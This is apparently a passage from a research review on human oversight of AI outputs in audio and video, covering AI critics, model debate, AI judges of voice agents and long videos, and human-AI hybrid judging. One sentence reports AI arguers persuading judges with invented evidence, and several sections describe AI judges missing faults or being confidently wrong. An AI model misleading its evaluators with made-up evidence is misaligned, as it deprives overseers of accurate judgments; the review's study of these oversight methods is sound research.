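| Source of the critiques | Corrected caption preferred |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 62.0% |
| Trained people, before a second person checked their work | 73.1% |
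| Trained people, after the second check | 89.8% |

The people who wrote the best critiques also produced the corrected captions used in the test, which gave their critiques an advantage. Still, AI critiques were much less useful for video than CriticGPT's were for code. This doesn't prove that video is harder for AI critics, because the video annotators were carefully selected experts, while the code reviewers were ordinary contractors. The benefit of the second check is easier to interpret, and it suggests that even well-trained people miss details in clips a few seconds long.

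### Debate between models

In a debate, two models defend different answers to the same question and reply to each other over several rounds, and a judge decides which answer is right. Debate may help if people can recognize a good rebuttal even when they couldn't have found the flaw themselves.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about short stories that the judges had not read. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% of the time without one. Debate therefore reduced their error rate by 70%, from 40% to 12%. Some of this improvement must have come from learning about the story, since judges without a debate knew nothing about it.

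Judges also tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, more convincing arguments led to more mistakes, perhaps because no opponent pointed out the invented evidence.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler format, in which people saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, with no replies. People did no better than without help. They could also search the web, so the debaters may have told them little that they couldn't find themselves. Jain and colleagues note that in earlier studies debate helped only when the debaters knew more than the judge.

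Long recordings create this kind of knowledge gap, because a model can process all 40 minutes of a podcast while the judge listens to 30 seconds. One debater could claim that the speaker gives two contradictory dates, and the judge could check both passages in under a minute. But a text-only debate would be a poor way to settle whether the speaker sounded impatient, and the judge would never learn of a fault that both debaters overlooked.

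### AI judges of voice conversations

Unlike an AI critic or debater, an AI judge can give a score that replaces a person's. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, tested such a judge at the software company Salesforce. Three trained people and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 209 recordings of a customer-service voice agent on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. The model received the audio without a transcript. In the table below, a rank correlation of 1 means that two raters put the recordings in exactly the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

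| Quality | AI score within one point of the human average | Rank correlation, AI and a person | Rank correlation, two people | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of accents | 92.3% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 4.88 |
| Clarity of speech | 90.9% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 4.43 |
| Clarity of the audio | 89.0% | 0.25 | 0.47 | 4.33 |
| Natural delivery | 67.5% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 3.94 |
| Pronunciation of names, numbers and similar details | 66.5% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 4.71 |
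| Audio quality during interruptions | 60.3% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 3.20 |
| Adapting to the caller's pace | 48.8% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 4.03 |
| Overall fidelity | 43.5% | −0.01 | 0.11 | 4.38 |

The high percentages in the first column are less impressive than they look. The average human score for handling accents was 4.88, so a program that gave every recording a 5 would also usually be within a point. On five of the eight qualities, the AI system agreed with people's rankings about as well as people agreed with one another's, but this is a low standard because people hardly agreed on most qualities.

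Sayyad and colleagues also deliberately damaged some recordings. One kind of damage was clipping, which cuts off the loudest parts of a sound and causes harsh distortion. The average human score for audio clarity dropped by at least a point on all eight clipped recordings, while the AI score dropped on none. The AI system lowered its score for natural delivery on four of them, which people didn't do for any. It seems to have detected the distortion but scored it as a flaw in how the agent spoke. A developer who tracked only the AI system's audio clarity scores would have missed the problem.

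The main argument for AI judges is that they cost less. A person needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute conversation, so three people who each score the same 100 conversations a week need about 35 hours in total. An AI system can score them for a few dollars. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that people cost roughly 100 times as much. They say the gap remains that large even if people review the two least reliable qualities in full and spot-check 10% of the rest.

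That last claim is hard to accept. Scoring even two qualities means listening to every conversation, which at normal speed takes at least 8.3 hours for one person, or 25 hours in total for three. The full saving is possible only if people stop scoring those two qualities or score them in only a sample of the conversations.

Random spot checks can also miss a fault that the AI judge never detects. If clipping affects five of 100 recordings each week and a person checks ten at random, the chance of hearing at least one clipped recording is 42% in a single week and 88% over four weeks. A simple program that detects clipping could send every affected recording to a person, as Sayyad and colleagues suggest, but this works only for faults the developer already knows about.

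Developers also have to repeat the checks when they change the model that scores the recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the recordings about as well as the first model did, but its audio clarity scores averaged 1.5 points below people's. If the pass mark had stayed the same, switching models would have made the voice agent appear to get worse.

### Where judges of very long videos lose the evidence

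An AI judge given days of video also has to choose what to examine. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) uses seven collections of YouTube videos, each about 100 hours long and on a different subject. Its questions require evidence from two distant parts of a collection. The judge picks the better of two answers that differ in visual details a transcript doesn't reveal, such as the color of an object.

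Search software divides the 100 hours into 12,000 chunks of 30 seconds and selects the 64 that seem most relevant to the question. It then takes two frames from each of those. The judge receives these 128 frames and the sound or a transcript of the selected chunks, so it sees material from only about 0.5% of the collection.

The best judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, chose the intended answer 75.4% of the time. People agreed with the intended answer on 93.0% of 152 sampled pairs. Human checking cost about $4.70 a pair, too little to pay for a search through 100 hours of video, so the two figures don't measure people and AI on the same task.

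Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong and looked for the cause of each mistake.

| What went wrong | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|
| The search never selected the deciding evidence | 61% |
| The search found the right chunk, but neither frame showed the deciding moment | 15% |
| The judge had the evidence but reasoned badly, often because of misleading material from other chunks | 16% |
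| The judge misread a frame that showed the answer | 6% |
| The benchmark's own answer was probably wrong | 2% |

In about three-quarters of these cases, the judge chose an answer without seeing the deciding evidence. A contact sheet could mislead a human evaluator in the same way. But better search may help less than the table suggests. When Qwen 3.7 Flash searched only the two relevant segments, about an hour of video, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.6%, which removed only 19% of its mistakes. The judge still saw just two frames from each of 64 of the hour's 120 chunks, so it could easily miss a brief gesture.

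The benchmark also gives a rough estimate of how much conversion lowers accuracy. Removing either the frames or the transcript lowered it by 2 to 7 percentage points. The transcript never contained the deciding detail, but it probably helped judges work out which scene they were looking at.

Some weaker judges reversed their verdict on roughly half of the pairs when the two answers swapped places. A developer can detect this easily by running every comparison in both orders and sending the inconsistent ones to a person.

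### Dividing the work between people and AI

In a summary of their work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two ways to combine human and AI judgment. In rater assistance, an AI system helps a person judge an output. In hybridization, people and AI judge separately, and the developer uses whichever judgment is likely to be more reliable for each item.

Jain and colleagues tested hybridization on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web and decided whether each sentence was accurate. It repeated this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict if confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several people.

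People were less accurate than the AI system overall, at 80.6% compared with 87.7%. On the 280 sentences with low AI confidence, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI system 60.5%. The gain from sending these sentences to people is

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI accuracy on that share),

or (280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

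Hybridization depends on the AI system being uncertain when it is wrong, and often it wasn't. The AI checker made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences it was uncertain about. It was confident about the other 125 or so, so no person would review them. Spot-checking a random sample of confident verdicts would uncover some of them, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

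Bridgers and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI judges become better, because people are the source of information about human values. One reader objected that people give inconsistent answers and that a capable AI system could predict what a human committee would decide. Bridgers and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the prediction was right.

### When people rely too much on the aid

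An aid can make people less accurate if they trust it when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 difficult sentences by showing different groups different parts of the AI checker's work. People who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, a difference that could be due to chance.

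People who also saw the AI system's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, reaching 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. If the AI system is right with probability a, and the aid raises people's accuracy by g when it is right and lowers it by h when it is wrong, the overall change is

a × g − (1 − a) × h.

Here the AI system was right in 60.5% of cases, and its help raised people's accuracy on those cases by about 14.7 percentage points. A loss of 22.5 points on the cases it got wrong would cancel the entire benefit. With a more accurate AI system, people's average accuracy would improve even if they copied every verdict, but they would then catch none of its mistakes.

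Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when people who saw only the search results and quotations rated the 280 sentences. Some of this increase may reflect practice, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and people who had already taken part could join the later one. In a final round, unaided people were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly in that round, and people who saw the AI system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than people with no help. An aid that works for new contractors may therefore need to be changed or removed as they gain experience.

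### Aids tested in more than one medium

AI judges have been tested the most broadly. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI preferences with human ones on 3,725 pairs of outputs, covering text, images, audio, video and 3D objects. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with people 66.5% of the time when it could also call a pair equal. Models did particularly badly on generated audio, 3D objects and edited images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, so this pattern may have changed. The pairs could also have been harder in some media than in others.

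Hybridization has helped with both text and images. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which image classification improved when an AI system passed uncertain cases to people. The best evidence on AI critiques that assist human reviewers comes from summaries and code. CHAI uses critiques of video, but people write them. The debate experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues used text, and Christiano's game about a hidden picture was only an informal trial.

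None of these studies gave people the same aid for the same content in two media. The rise from 27% to 45% in the share of planted flaws found is therefore weak evidence of how much AI critiques would help someone checking a podcast. An AI critic working from a transcript might catch a contradiction between two dates, but it couldn't warn the listener about anything the transcript left out.
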